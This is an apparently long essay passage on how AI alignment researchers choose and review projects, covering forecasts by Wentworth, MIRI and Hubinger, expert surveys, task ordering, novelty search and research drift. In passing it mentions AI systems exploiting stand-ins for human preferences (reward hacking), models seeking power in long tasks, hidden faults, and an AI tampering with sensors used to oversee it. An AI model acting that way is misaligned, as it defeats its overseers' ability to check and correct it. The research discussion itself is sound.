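*How Hard a Problem Is Alignment* uses the same five grades and estimates that roughly 10 to 20 percent of the work is done. It points out that clear evidence for an Apollo-sized problem would be a strong reason for much more funding. Finding out which grade is right can therefore be a useful project even if it doesn't align any system. A team of four has to choose one grade to plan for, but a large organisation can plan for several. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, for example, describes a mix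 of research intended to cover a wide range of scenarios.

### Does partial progress count?

In 2025 Wentworth argued that a solution to a subproblem is worthless unless it still applies once the main bottleneck is solved. His original *The Plan* (2021) made the related point that no reasonable amount of work on how far gliders fly will get anyone to the moon. To extend the comparison, years spent making a glider's wings lighter would contribute little to a rocket, which hardly needs wings. A filter that reads a model's written reasoning could likewise become useless if the eventual solution to alignment involves models that don't reason in words.

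Ryan Greenblatt replied that many fields have no single central problem. Road safety seems a fair example, since seat belts, better junctions and laws against drink-driving each saved lives without anyone first solving a central problem of road deaths.

Similar work can have very different value depending on whether alignment has one bottleneck or many independent problems. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people have a 5 percent chance of solving a bottleneck in time, and a side result has a one-in-five chance of still being useful once it is solved. If the result would then add ten percentage points to the chance of success, it is worth 0.05 × 0.2 × 10, or 0.1 points. Now suppose instead that there are twenty independent problems, each with a 2 percent chance of causing disaster. Removing one raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 0.98²⁰ to 0.98¹⁹, or from 66.8 to 68.1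 percent, which is more than ten times the gain from the side result.

I think Wentworth and Greenblatt are each right about some of the scenarios. If alignment is like the steam engine, it probably consists of many separate faults that engineers can fix one at a time. If it is closer to P vs NP, most partial results will turn out to address a different problem. Wentworth's argument is a reason to lower the formula's *needed* figures in the hard scenario, and Greenblatt's is a reason not to lower them in every scenario.

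Someone who thinks Wentworth is wrong about the field can still use his condition. For each result on the roadmap, they can ask whether anyone would use it if the largest problem there disappeared. Rules that let outside inspectors into a laboratory would still be useful after almost any technical breakthrough, but a probe tuned to one family of models might not be.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

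Some roadmaps like this are now old enough to check. *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (Hoang, 2018) divides the problem into five jobs and gives each to a character. Erin collects data. Dave uses the data to infer the likely state of the world, and Charlie scores how desirable that state is. Bob turns the scores into rewards, and Alice learns to act in ways that earn them.

Hoang hoped these jobs were independent enough for people to tackle separately, but his own account makes this doubtful. Alice might find it easier to feed Erin false data than to improve the world, so Bob also has to reward her for keeping the other three accurate. Developers have since merged several of the jobs in language models, which use a single network to learn about the world and much of what people like and dislike.

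The techniques he favoured had mixed success. He called reinforcement learning the most promising framework for large-scale AI, and it has become a central part of training, though today's models first learn by predicting text. He favoured inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their actions, as the starting point for finding out what people want. He also gave an important role to Byzantine fault tolerance, which keeps a system working when some of its parts are malicious. Neither has become a standard way to align language models.

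His descriptions of the problem have lasted better. He warned that AI systems would find unforeseen ways to exploit any stand-in for what people want, now an everyday problem called reward hacking. He also wanted a solution that any company could plug into its own system with minimal effort, because companies in a race would reject an expensive one, which is still the difficulty with adoption. He argued that there was at least a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2025, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. That did not happen, but one miss is only weak evidence against a 10 percent forecast.

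The method that did become standard for learning preferences was already in print, in the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues. They showed people pairs of short clips of an AI agent's behaviour and asked which was better, trained a model to predict the answers, and used its predictions as the agent's reward. Developers later used the same approach to turn language models into helpful assistants.

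This is the clearest success in the record, but the method made products better, so companies had their own reasons to adopt it, and somebody might well have developed it anyway. It also depends on people being able to tell which behaviour is better, so the 2017 work has so far proved relevant only to the easy scenario.

*The Plan* is unusual because Wentworth put numbers in it and later revisited them. He wanted to resolve basic confusions about what agents are, then build an AI that learns human values and pursues them. Most of his work concerns natural abstraction, the idea that some summaries of the world are useful to any mind. In the standard example, a gas in a box, collisions between molecules soon destroy almost all information about where each one is going, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all describe the gas by its energy, its volume and the number of molecules.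 He hopes that concepts like "tree" or "person" work the same way.

| Year | What Wentworth forecast or reported |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Better than even odds of working in time. A shared framework for the field in about five years. Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions, ready to demonstrate by mid-2022. |
| 2022 | Theory considerably faster than expected, practice mildly slower. An attempt to calculate abstractions in a simple simulated world basically failed. |
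| 2024 | Odds below 50 percent. Hope of a shared framework largely gone. Three to four months on an image editor "a pretty major mistake". |
| 2025 | Plan little changed. The next foothold unknown. |

Wentworth pointed out in 2022 that theory running ahead of practice could be a sign that the theory was losing touch with reality. The image editor was an attempt to close the gap between them quickly. He and his colleague David hoped it would either work or at least show them what was wrong, but it did neither.

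Wentworth was, by his own account, mainly wrong about the speed. His forecast that understanding abstraction would matter is still open, because nobody has finished the work and tried to use it. One commenter on the 2025 update doubted this forecast too, arguing that concepts such as love and humour depend on the kind of mind that has them, so an AI might have no natural version of them for researchers to find. If so, abstraction is less of a shared bottleneck than it appears in his roadmap.

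MIRI has changed its forecast more drastically. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI concentrated on the theory of agents from 2013 and on a new, engineering-heavy research programme from 2017. By December 2020, Soares judged that this programme had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its main priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

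MIRI had changed two of its estimates. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and it was surprised by how seriously the public and policymakers took warnings about extinction after the release of ChatGPT. It still thought that policy work was very unlikely to succeed. The formula suits this sort of decision, since a project with poor odds can be the right choice if every alternative has worse odds.

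Some people disagreed with the change. One staff member argued in a footnote that MIRI could contribute most through research, especially technical work to support safety standards. A commenter thought that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their failure was only weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. Another worried that if alignment seemed to go well for a few years, an organisation whose whole message was that alignment is hard could lose its credibility, even if the progress was illusory.

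Hubinger has also revisited old forecasts. At the beginning of 2024, he listed three ways models might become misaligned in training and estimated the probability that each would be catastrophic. He gave 5 to 10 percent to the danger that learning to predict text would by itself produce a misaligned agent, and has since lowered this to between 1 and 5 percent. He gave 10 to 15 percent to reinforcement learning bringing out a bad character already latent in the model. Researchers have seen this happen, but only in forms that were easy to spot. He gave the highest probability, 20 to 25 percent, to training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where gathering resources and power is useful. At the end of 2025, he thought developers had hardly begun such training, so that forecast had not yet been tested.

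The mood has swung most visibly in interpretability. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the excitement after researchers identified meaningful features in a deliberately simple network of 512 neurons. Tens of millions of dollars followed, but by 2024–2025 people in the field were confused and miserable again.

These cases are too few to give a success rate, and people who publish their forecasts and return to them are probably better than average at forecasting. But the cases do suggest that a roadmap entry is safer written as a problem ("people can tell what a system is trying to do") than as a technique ("inverse reinforcement learning"), because techniques go out of date faster. They also suggest that anyone who expects a new theory to be ready in five years should probably lower the *done in time* figure.

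### Asking the experts

A planner might prefer to use other people's estimates. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area they knew, respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale: that solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" was the product of its two average scores, with a maximum of 25.

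The top-ranked area, with 21.25, was work on how abilities emerge as models grow. Next came tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, followed by tests for deception and related abilities, and monitoring of AI agents. Six of the top ten areas were about testing for dangerous capabilities.

The exact order means very little. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it 5. If a fourth had given it 3, its average importance would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise score to about 19.1, dropping it from first place to joint fourth. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as directional.

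The two scores roughly match *needed* and *done in time*, but the survey has no score for *others do it anyway*, so a funder using the ranking would have to estimate that herself. For example, testing models for dangerous capabilities may be very promising, but companies and governments may pay for it without her. The survey also defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, so an area can score highly without bringing anyone closer to aligning superintelligence. And because the organisers mainly recruited people who had published papers in each area, many respondents were probably rating their own line of work.

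The more useful finding may be the list of eight areas that respondents considered highly important but not tractable with $10 million and two years. Some are security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain and "confidential computing", which shields data while a computer is working on it. Others concern understanding models deeply, including how to elicit a model's knowledge. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a separate ranking by the security company Irregular, has a similar pattern. Many of its most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out, and no single organisation could take them all on. A small team should probably leave the eight areas to someone with more money, but a government looking for a gap to fill could start with them.

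### How often to redraw it

O'Brien and colleagues began consulting experts in October 2024 and published in May 2025. Seven months is quick for a survey, but at the pace of research in 2026, part of a roadmap can go out of date in that time. In January 2026, a team could reasonably have planned to spend the year finding better ways to reduce some well-measured fault in a small model. By the autumn, Chen and colleagues had shown that agents could do this kind of work in hours.

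If AI agents raise the chance that somebody else does project A from 0.7 to 0.9, its total in the first calculation falls from 0.079 to 0.026, just below project B's 0.029. This happens even if estimates of how hard alignment is stay the same.

A sensible rhythm for now would be to check the numbers every three months and redraw the whole page every six. Some events should prompt a new look at once:

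- A new model can do the project's main task.
- Another team publishes the result, or announces that it is about to.
- A result that several paths depend on fails.
- A government or a leading developer adopts or drops a commitment that some path relies on.

The planner can also set her own trigger in advance for changing the plan. In 2021 Wentworth wrote that his strategy would need to change a lot only if powerful AI came within 18 to 24 months, because he would need that long to assemble the best solution available. This is a good trigger because it is based on how long the fallback takes, and it keeps him from reconsidering his whole plan at every piece of news.

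A team can redraw its roadmap often without changing projects often. If it switched twice a year, it would never finish anything like project B. It could adopt the rule of switching only when the new favourite is at least twice as valuable as the present project on two successive maps. The exception is when somebody else has already produced the result, in which case the team should stop. Under this rule, a team working on project A would stay with it even if A were valued at 0.040 and the new favourite at 0.063, and would look again in six months.

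## Choosing what to do next: the weakest step or open exploration

A team that has settled on a project still has to decide which part to do first. The written path shows which results depend on which, but a team can often test a late step long before finishing the early ones. The lie-detector researchers could begin by collecting thousands of easy statements, which they know how to do, or by trying a rough probe on a few hard ones, where it may well fail.

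### Starting with the step most likely to fail

Suppose that a project consists of two tasks, both necessary. Each takes a month, and the team learns only at the end of the month whether the task has worked. One has a 0.9 probability of working and the other 0.4. The average time before the team either finishes or has to stop is

doubtful task first: 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 months

safe task first: 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 months.

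The project succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 in either order, so starting with the doubtful task only makes failed projects end sooner. A team that kept trying new projects with the same odds would succeed about once every 3.9 months if it always started with the doubtful task, and about once every 5.3 months if it always started with the safe one.

In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), Jacob Steinhardt recommends a more careful version of this rule. He used to do the easy parts of a project first, then hit an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan. After over a year of little progress, he changed his approach and then completed a project every four months on average. This is one researcher's account of his own work, and he says other changes helped too.

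His rule takes account of how long a task lasts as well as how likely it is to fail. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90 percent chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40 percent chance. Doing the easy task first saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average, because he can skip the hard task if the easy one fails. Doing the hard task first saves only 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes. The easy task should therefore come first, although it will probably succeed. In general, the task with the larger value of

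(1 − *p*) / *t*

should come first, where *p* is its probability of success and *t* the time it takes. Steinhardt thought this method became unmanageable with many tasks, because the number of possible orders grows so quickly. But if the tasks are independent, sorting them by this ratio gives the best order, since swapping two neighbours doesn't change the expected time spent on any of the others.

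The ratio applies when a failure becomes apparent only at the end of a task. If a failure could become apparent at any time, Steinhardt would instead rank tasks by their failure rate, ln(1/*p*) / *t*. This rate is about 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, which reverses the order. The probabilities are guesses, and the choice hardly matters when two tasks are this close.

A cheap trial usually saves more time than a better order. Someone who has to prepare a large dataset before training a model on it can first download a few thousand examples and read some of them. In the two-month project above, suppose that a three-day trial, about 0.1 months, would expose half of the cases in which the doubtful task is going to fail, and never raise a false alarm. The average time then falls to

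0.1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.2 months.

Steinhardt also recommends building a prototype in which one difficult component cheats, for instance by looking up the right answers. This tests how well the whole system could work if that component were perfect. The lie-detector team could take a model with a hidden fault, tell the people working on repair exactly which of its statements are lies, and see whether they can fix it. If they can't, a more accurate probe won't make their repair method work. Steinhardt warns against cheating on the component that causes most of the uncertainty, because the prototype would then leave that uncertainty unresolved.

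Steinhardt points out that someone who tries an idea once and fails may have tested only a thousandth of the ways to carry it out. A project with three steps and ten variants of each step has 30 variants to test if the steps are independent, but 1,000 combinations if they affect one another. Nobody can try all of those, so he looks for the reason behind a failure and asks which other variants would fail for the same reason. He doesn't consider an idea ruled out just because he feels discouraged.

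### Whether the hardest part is worth attacking

*Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to alignment. Suppose an agenda needs solutions to problems A, B and C, and C looks so hard that it may have no solution. If researchers start with A and then cannot solve C, their work on A will have been wasted. They are most at risk of starting with A when it gives quick feedback, because they constantly feel they are making progress. The post makes an exception for work on A that would help with C or show whether C is tractable.

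One commenter thought a frightening C was a reason to re-examine the goal. Before working on C, the commenter would ask whether the whole problem is solvable in principle, whether people could get most of the value without solving C, and whether they could easily check that their approaches to A and B work. The commenter's example was a company that matches parents with childcare and wants everyone to see up-to-date bookings at all times, even with no internet connection. Taken literally, this is impossible, because a database spread over several machines cannot stay both fully consistent and always available when the connection between them fails. An engineer who started with that requirement would make no progress, even though slightly out-of-date bookings would be good enough in practice.

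The post's author replied that a business can solve part of its problem and make some money, whereas an AI that is 90 percent aligned would still kill everyone. The commenter doubted this, and added that solutions to A and B might support an imperfect solution to C or lead to a route that avoids C. Like Wentworth and Greenblatt, they disagreed about whether alignment has one central bottleneck.

The case for starting with C therefore depends on C being necessary, so it is worth spending a few days looking for a path that avoids C before spending a year trying to solve it. C also has to be something a person can work on. Another commenter repeated Hamming's condition that an important problem needs a reasonable attack, and suggested that solving easier versions of a hard problem builds the tools and intuition for the full one. The post's author proposed drawing the problem as a tree and repeatedly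 splitting the hardest part until it is clear how to do each piece. This is probably the most practical form of the advice. A researcher who has no idea how to make a probe work on a superintelligence can still split off a smaller question, such as whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as statements get harder.

### Perez's case for following results

All of this assumes that the team has a path. *How I select alignment research projects*, by Ethan Perez of Anthropic, describes two ways of choosing what to work on, both of which Perez uses. The top-down approach is to pick a problem and look for a way to tackle it. The bottom-up approach is to notice that a technique seems to be working, follow it, and think through what it is useful for during the project or afterwards. Perez believes alignment researchers underrate the bottom-up approach.

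He starts with a topic that other people consider important, such as whether models can tell when someone is testing them, and tries an experiment that takes between a few minutes and a day. If the result looks interesting, he writes up the day's experiments and why they might matter, sends the document to colleagues, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue. If the direction turns out to be unimportant, he has spent a few hours on it.

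One of Perez's projects needed many test questions to find out whether models would express a desire for power or have other undesirable traits. He was paying a company whose workers wrote the questions, and each round took about a week. He became convinced that language models should be able to write them, and he spent a weekend trying it, though this wasn't part of any plan he had made. By the end of the weekend he had a set of working tests, and the method went on to produce hundreds. He dropped his other project because this one was much more promising.

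Perez considers it a warning sign when an experiment takes more than a day to give a result, and a more serious one when a project needs a month of preparation before its first experiment. He allows exceptions for very good ideas. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned language models into assistants, probably took its developers many months of preparation. He also warns about projects that make some progress but never produce a clear result. People in the middle of such a project will always think that more work would be useful, so Perez keeps a few alternatives in mind and asks himself whether he would rather be doing one of them.

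Perez's method includes more planning than it first appears to. He often writes a two-page outline and sends it to people whose judgement he respects, relying on them to ask "what if we actually solved this?" He finds that the most relevant criticism at that stage is often that the project would not be very important even if it were extremely successful.

He says his approach suits some situations much better than others:

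- It works best just after a more capable kind of model appears, because nobody has yet tried the easy experiments.
- It works less well in an area where people have already done those experiments, or where they need a particular safety problem solved before they build larger models.
- Junior researchers will probably do worse with it unless a mentor can tell them whether their general direction makes sense.
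- It is a poor fit for conceptual questions. When his colleagues wanted to build a model with a deliberately hidden fault, Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which fault would be worth demonstrating, and no quick experiment could have told him.
- It is the wrong approach for anyone who thinks that existing agendas are unpromising or already get too much attention.

A critic of the interview argued that choosing what seems quick, easy and popular leads to mediocre projects. The critic said such projects reliably produce publications, but somebody else would have done something similar. In the formula for relevance, they are likely to be *done in time*, but it is also likely that *others do it anyway*. Perez answered that some fairly promising agendas have hardly anyone working on them, so one fast team could double the good work on one of them.

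Both claims can be true of different topics, so a researcher following Perez's method should find out how many people are already working on her topic. AI agents make quick trials less work for her and for everyone else who might get the same result first.

### Experiments on searching without a goal

Perez still has a rough goal. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that having an ambitious goal can itself be an obstacle to reaching it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested this with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm copied and randomly altered the networks that scored best.

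In one version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, the exit played no part in the score. A robot scored higher the further it finished from the places where other robots had finished, now or earlier. The novelty of a result *x* was its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the *i*th nearest of the earlier or current results. The hard maze had dead ends close to the exit, so a robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it.

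| Maze | Scored by closeness to the exit | Scored by novelty | Scored at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved it | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tried |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials. It also did better on a harder task, in which a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its robots averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 for robots selected for distance.

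The last row of the table is the most relevant to research. Once the robots could wander out of the maze, they could always find somewhere new to stop without learning anything about mazes, and novelty search almost always failed. Selecting for closeness to the exit did no better. Lehman and Stanley took novelty search's failure as confirmation that it needs limits on what can happen. They also acknowledged that novelty search doesn't tend to improve a solution once it finds one, and suggested switching to an objective at that point.

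In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether an algorithm could recreate images that people had bred on a website called Picbreeder. Users of the site chose the images they liked from a set of random variations, and could continue from images that others had bred. Woolley and Stanley set six of the resulting images as targets for Picbreeder's algorithm, which they changed to favour whatever looked most like the target. It reached the two simplest in 14 and 11 of 20 runs, a third in one run, and the other three never. One of those three was a skull that people had bred in 74 generations. The algorithm did not reach it in 30,000 generations, even with ten times as many images in each.

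The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Someone who wanted a skull would have thrown them all away, and would have done so sooner with a better measure of likeness. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes that the more ambitious an objective is, the less measuring progress toward it can guide the search. Stanley and Lehman later wrote a book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, that also covers objectives in human life. According to FoAM's reading notes on the book, it questions the assumption that the best way to achieve anything worthwhile is to make it an objective first.

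These experiments are good evidence against choosing research because it resembles a solution. A project with "deception" in its title may lead nowhere, while one that looks unrelated to alignment may turn out to be necessary. The experiments are weaker evidence against backchaining, because the robots had no map and the algorithm only measured their distance from the exit. Someone with a map could trace a route back from the exit in a few seconds, including the stretch where the robot has to move away from the exit. The argument against backchaining is therefore strongest for people who believe their map of alignment is mostly wrong.

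Another difficulty is that Woolley and Stanley chose the skull after people had found it, from a large collection of unplanned images. They reply that the result to admire is the whole collection, since Picbreeder reliably produces interesting pictures of some kind. That would be enough for a website or for evolution, but alignment researchers need one particular result, and a wide range of other interesting discoveries would not replace it. The robots also had tens of thousands of attempts that each took little effort, and an unmistakable sign of success, while a small research team may get a dozen attempts and no such sign.

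### If no existing agenda is close

Some people who distrust the present map of alignment recommend a much stricter kind of exploration than Perez does. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, by TsviBT, who has worked on these problems for about a decade, assumes that alignment is probably harder than anything humanity has ever done and that nobody is remotely close to knowing how to find a solution. On this view, most of what people call alignment research is like trying to reach the moon in ancient Greece by drawing it with the naked eye, because the drawings improve without bringing anyone closer to building a rocket.

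TsviBT recommends repeatedly inventing complete proposals for a useful, safe AI and working out the basic reason each one fails. A beginner should break about five, do something else for a while, then invent and break one or two more. The proposals should be complete because someone who studies only one component can keep moving the difficulty into another without noticing. After each failure, the researcher should guess a broad rule, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to refute it.

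The guide presents this advice confidently but acknowledges that it offers no evidence. TsviBT does not know whether mentoring people in this way has succeeded, and thinks that stopping the development of more capable AI matters more. The method's only sign of success is the researcher's own failure to break a proposal, so it depends heavily on her being an honest and skilful critic.

Perez and TsviBT would give the same newcomer almost opposite advice. Perez has seen junior researchers spend a month or more reading critiques and lose the will to try anything, so he would tell her to run an experiment this afternoon. TsviBT warns that anyone who sticks to convenient experimental questions will be doing ordinary science, which is too slow to solve alignment. Perez would not recommend his method to someone who thinks existing agendas are unpromising, which explains most of the difference. The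 newcomer therefore needs a provisional view on whether any existing agenda could work. Breaking five proposals may be a good way to form that view, even if she then follows Perez, and it would take only a few weeks.

### What three historical studies counted

In the 1960s, the US Defense Department ran Project Hindsight to find out what it had gained from its spending on research. Teams compared recent weapons systems with the ones they had replaced and traced the discoveries and inventions behind the improvements. Sherwin and Isenson reported in *Project Hindsight* that a better weapon usually combined many separate innovations, almost none of which came from research without a practical aim.

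The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research, commissioned a reply called TRACES, published in 1968. Its researchers traced the scientific origins of five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. In a study published in 1976, the physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps asked specialists to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, then identified the articles that had made those advances possible.

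| Study | Successes | Period | Main count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 20 weapons systems | Since the Second World War | 710 events: 91 percent technology, 9 percent science, including 0.3 percent undirected science |
| TRACES | 5 innovations | About 50 years | About 340 events: 70 percent research without a practical mission, 20 percent research with one, 10 percent development |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 medical advances | No fixed limit | 529 key articles: 41 percent without a clinical aim |

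Much of the contradiction comes from the studies covering different periods. In TRACES, research without a practical mission was most common between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, and about nine-tenths of it was complete ten years before. Hindsight ignored everything before the end of the war, so it left out most of the period when such research would have appeared. Suppose, with invented figures, that an innovation depends on 40 undirected discoveries and 60 directed ones, and that 36 of the undirected and 10 of the directed ones are more than 20 years old. Undirected research makes up 40 percent of all the discoveries, but a study of only the last 20 years would count 4 undirected discoveries out of 54, or about 7 percent.

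The results also depended on which successes were studied. A new weapon that does the same job as an old one is probably mostly improved engineering. TRACES selected innovations with a long scientific history, and it covered only five, so replacing one or two could have changed the result considerably. All three studies counted major and minor discoveries equally.

Comroe and Dripps also defined basic research loosely. They classed 62 percent of their key articles as basic, but they counted any research into mechanisms, including work with a clinical aim. Researchers at Brunel University re-examined the study in 2003, using the care of newborn babies as their example. They found that only 2 to 21 percent of the underlying research was basic, and concluded that the original result was not repeatable.

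Officials also argued over Hindsight's wording before its release, according to the journalist Daniel Greenberg, whose account is cited in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019). A draft described the contribution of recent undirected research as very small. After the NSF and another government office expressed concern, the writers changed this to say that the contributions of recent science "were greatest when the effort was oriented".

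None of these studies shows that anyone could have picked the useful work in advance, because all of them started from successes. They estimate what share of useful research was undirected, but a funder needs to know what share of undirected research will be useful. Suppose that 100 useful papers include 40 undirected and 60 directed ones. If scientists wrote 400 undirected and 600 directed papers in total, 10 percent of each kind were useful. If they wrote 4,000 undirected papers instead, only 1 percent of those were useful, but a study of the successes would still find 40 undirected and 60 directed papers. To test whether experts can recognise promising research, someone would have to record their choices beforehand and include the projects that failed. The few published alignment forecasts do this on a very small scale.

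One of Hindsight's findings suggests how far ahead people can plan. Only 10 percent of the innovations behind a new weapon existed when engineers designed its predecessor, 10 to 20 years earlier, so a detailed plan written then would have had to leave most of its steps blank. But nearly all of the missing innovations came from people working on practical needs, so planning less far ahead may have worked quite well.

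A more recent study, *Exploit or Explore?*, includes failed attempts, which the older studies left out. It uses records from laboratories that tried to find the three-dimensional structure of more than 300,000 biological molecules. In simulations where the laboratories never explored, meaning they never tried uncertain options to learn about them, they produced substantially less and earned fewer citations. This is better evidence for exploration, but the laboratories knew what they wanted and could tell when they had it. The study therefore supports leaving some room to explore within a plan, but provides little evidence about exploring without one.

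### A guide to choosing

| | Signs that favour the path | Signs that favour exploration |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest step | Someone can describe a test that it might fail | Nobody knows what a test would look like |
| Different people's paths | The same step appears in most of them | They have hardly any steps in common |
| The first experiment | It takes months to prepare | It takes a day |
| The systems under study | Researchers have worked on them for years | A new kind of model has just appeared |
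| Timing | People need the result before a known event | No decision depends on it soon |

The signs will often conflict, and the time the first experiment would take is then a good tie-breaker. An experiment that takes an afternoon hardly needs a justification, and its result may settle the question. One that takes six months should be part of a plausible path to a solution, or at least of a proposal that a good critic has tried to break.

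An exploratory project can't be expected to come with a complete path. But the person doing it should still be able to say:

- what she is confused about, in a sentence that another researcher would understand;
- what she expects to see, so that she can recognise a surprise;
- what somebody could do with the most exciting result she can realistically imagine;
- how much time she will spend before she either writes a path or stops.

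The third item is the hardest, but a rough answer will do. An answer such as "We might learn why probes fail on hard statements, and then someone could try to build one that doesn't" is enough to justify a month's work, though not a three-year grant.

The lie-detector team can test its weakest step with little work by trying a rough probe on hard statements. If accuracy drops and they can explain why, they can revise the path. If they can't explain it, two of them could spend a month looking at what the model computes when it gets such statements wrong, without deciding beforehand what kind of detector to build. They would stop after the month if none of the patterns they found appeared in a second model.

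## How researchers drift from the path, and how a review can catch it

The lie-detector researchers may give themselves a month and still be working on the same thing two years later. Suppose their trial on hard statements gives a muddled result, while accuracy on easy statements keeps improving and each improvement is enough for a paper. A new student joins and needs a project that will work. Soon three of the four researchers work only on easy statements, though nobody decided to abandon the hard ones. When the grant comes up for renewal, somebody has to explain how this work helps with superintelligence, and writes a path to fit what the team is already doing.

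A funder who reads only the application may not be able to tell this path from one that the team wrote first and then followed.

### Searching where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth claimed that most of the field had drifted like this. He compared the field to the drunk man in the old joke, who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers choose easy problems over ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He wrote the post to explain how this could happen, not to argue that it had, and for that argument he referred readers to his earlier writing and to Soares's criticism of particular plans.

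His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people's other evidence is misleading. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets small but tangible results, and stays. His funders can see that he is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether that progress matters.

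Selection of this kind can change a field quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and that each year half of the first group and a tenth of the second give up. After five years, about 3 people remain on the hard problem and 59 on the easy one, so 95 percent of them work on the easy problem, although nobody has been dishonest or even made a bad decision. Wentworth notes that this would happen even if the easy problem were the right one to work on.

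Companies can choose paths in the same way. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to powerful AI and needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another holds a view that, read loosely, sometimes permits racing. The executive may sincerely believe the second view, but he adopts it because it lets him keep racing. His staff then pass around a version that favors racing even more.

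Wentworth's other explanation is psychological. Carol, also imaginary, is working on eliciting latent knowledge when she notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. She sees nowhere to start, flinches, and goes back to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by saying that the full problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that the easier version is useful progress, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers the question, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

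One reader asked whether researchers really flinch from the hard problems, since they earn respect by pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that five years earlier, people had openly admitted that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to make a living, so they would look for funding for something vaguely related.

Carol's justifications are also respectable arguments, which weakens this explanation. Rohin Shah defends gradual progress, and Jan Leike plans to hand the harder problems to AI systems. Wentworth says that people argued out of one rationalisation will promptly find another. But a researcher with three good reasons would also have an answer to each objection, so the number of answers doesn't show who has flinched. A reviewer can learn more by asking what result would make her stop.

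To fix this, he proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community mostly separate from the present one. In his experience, such people see ways to start on problems where others see none. He offers little evidence for this beyond the people he has met.

Like Wentworth, Paul Christiano held in 2022 that many alignment projects miss the key difficulties, even though he disagrees with Yudkowsky about many things and is much more hopeful about ordinary machine-learning methods.

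### Replies to Wentworth

One commenter said that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew claimed to be working on the main problem, and that about 90 percent were doing work that looked good by that standard. The commenter argued that these people were clever and cared about the outcome, so they would want to know if their work obviously wouldn't help even if it succeeded. If Wentworth was right, he should be able to convince them that their agendas were doomed, but the commenter was pretty sure that he couldn't.

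Another commenter answered that one mistaken belief can hide the flaws in several plans. Someone attached to the idea of confining an AI may decide that no AI could become vastly more capable than people. That person will then also see no flaw in a plan to release AI systems gradually and recall any that misbehave.

In Wentworth's experience, people insist that their research is valuable, perhaps as one part of a larger solution, but rarely that it will solve alignment. He replied that making a useful part of a solution whose details nobody knows is itself difficult, and that these researchers have not done the work it requires.

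Capable people resist both good and bad arguments, so whether Wentworth could persuade them is weak evidence for either side. His point about the larger solution is more useful because a supervisor can check it by asking the researcher to describe a larger solution and say what their project would have to do in it.

One commenter replied instead that nobody can tell in advance which work will pay off. For years, critics of neural networks said they only learned surface patterns and made no progress towards real intelligence. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and the paper that introduced scaling laws for language models went almost unnoticed when it came out. The commenter thought that at least 90 percent of the papers at a leading AI conference were useless for building general AI. Yet the field was still moving alarmingly fast, which suggests that a few people doing good work can be enough.

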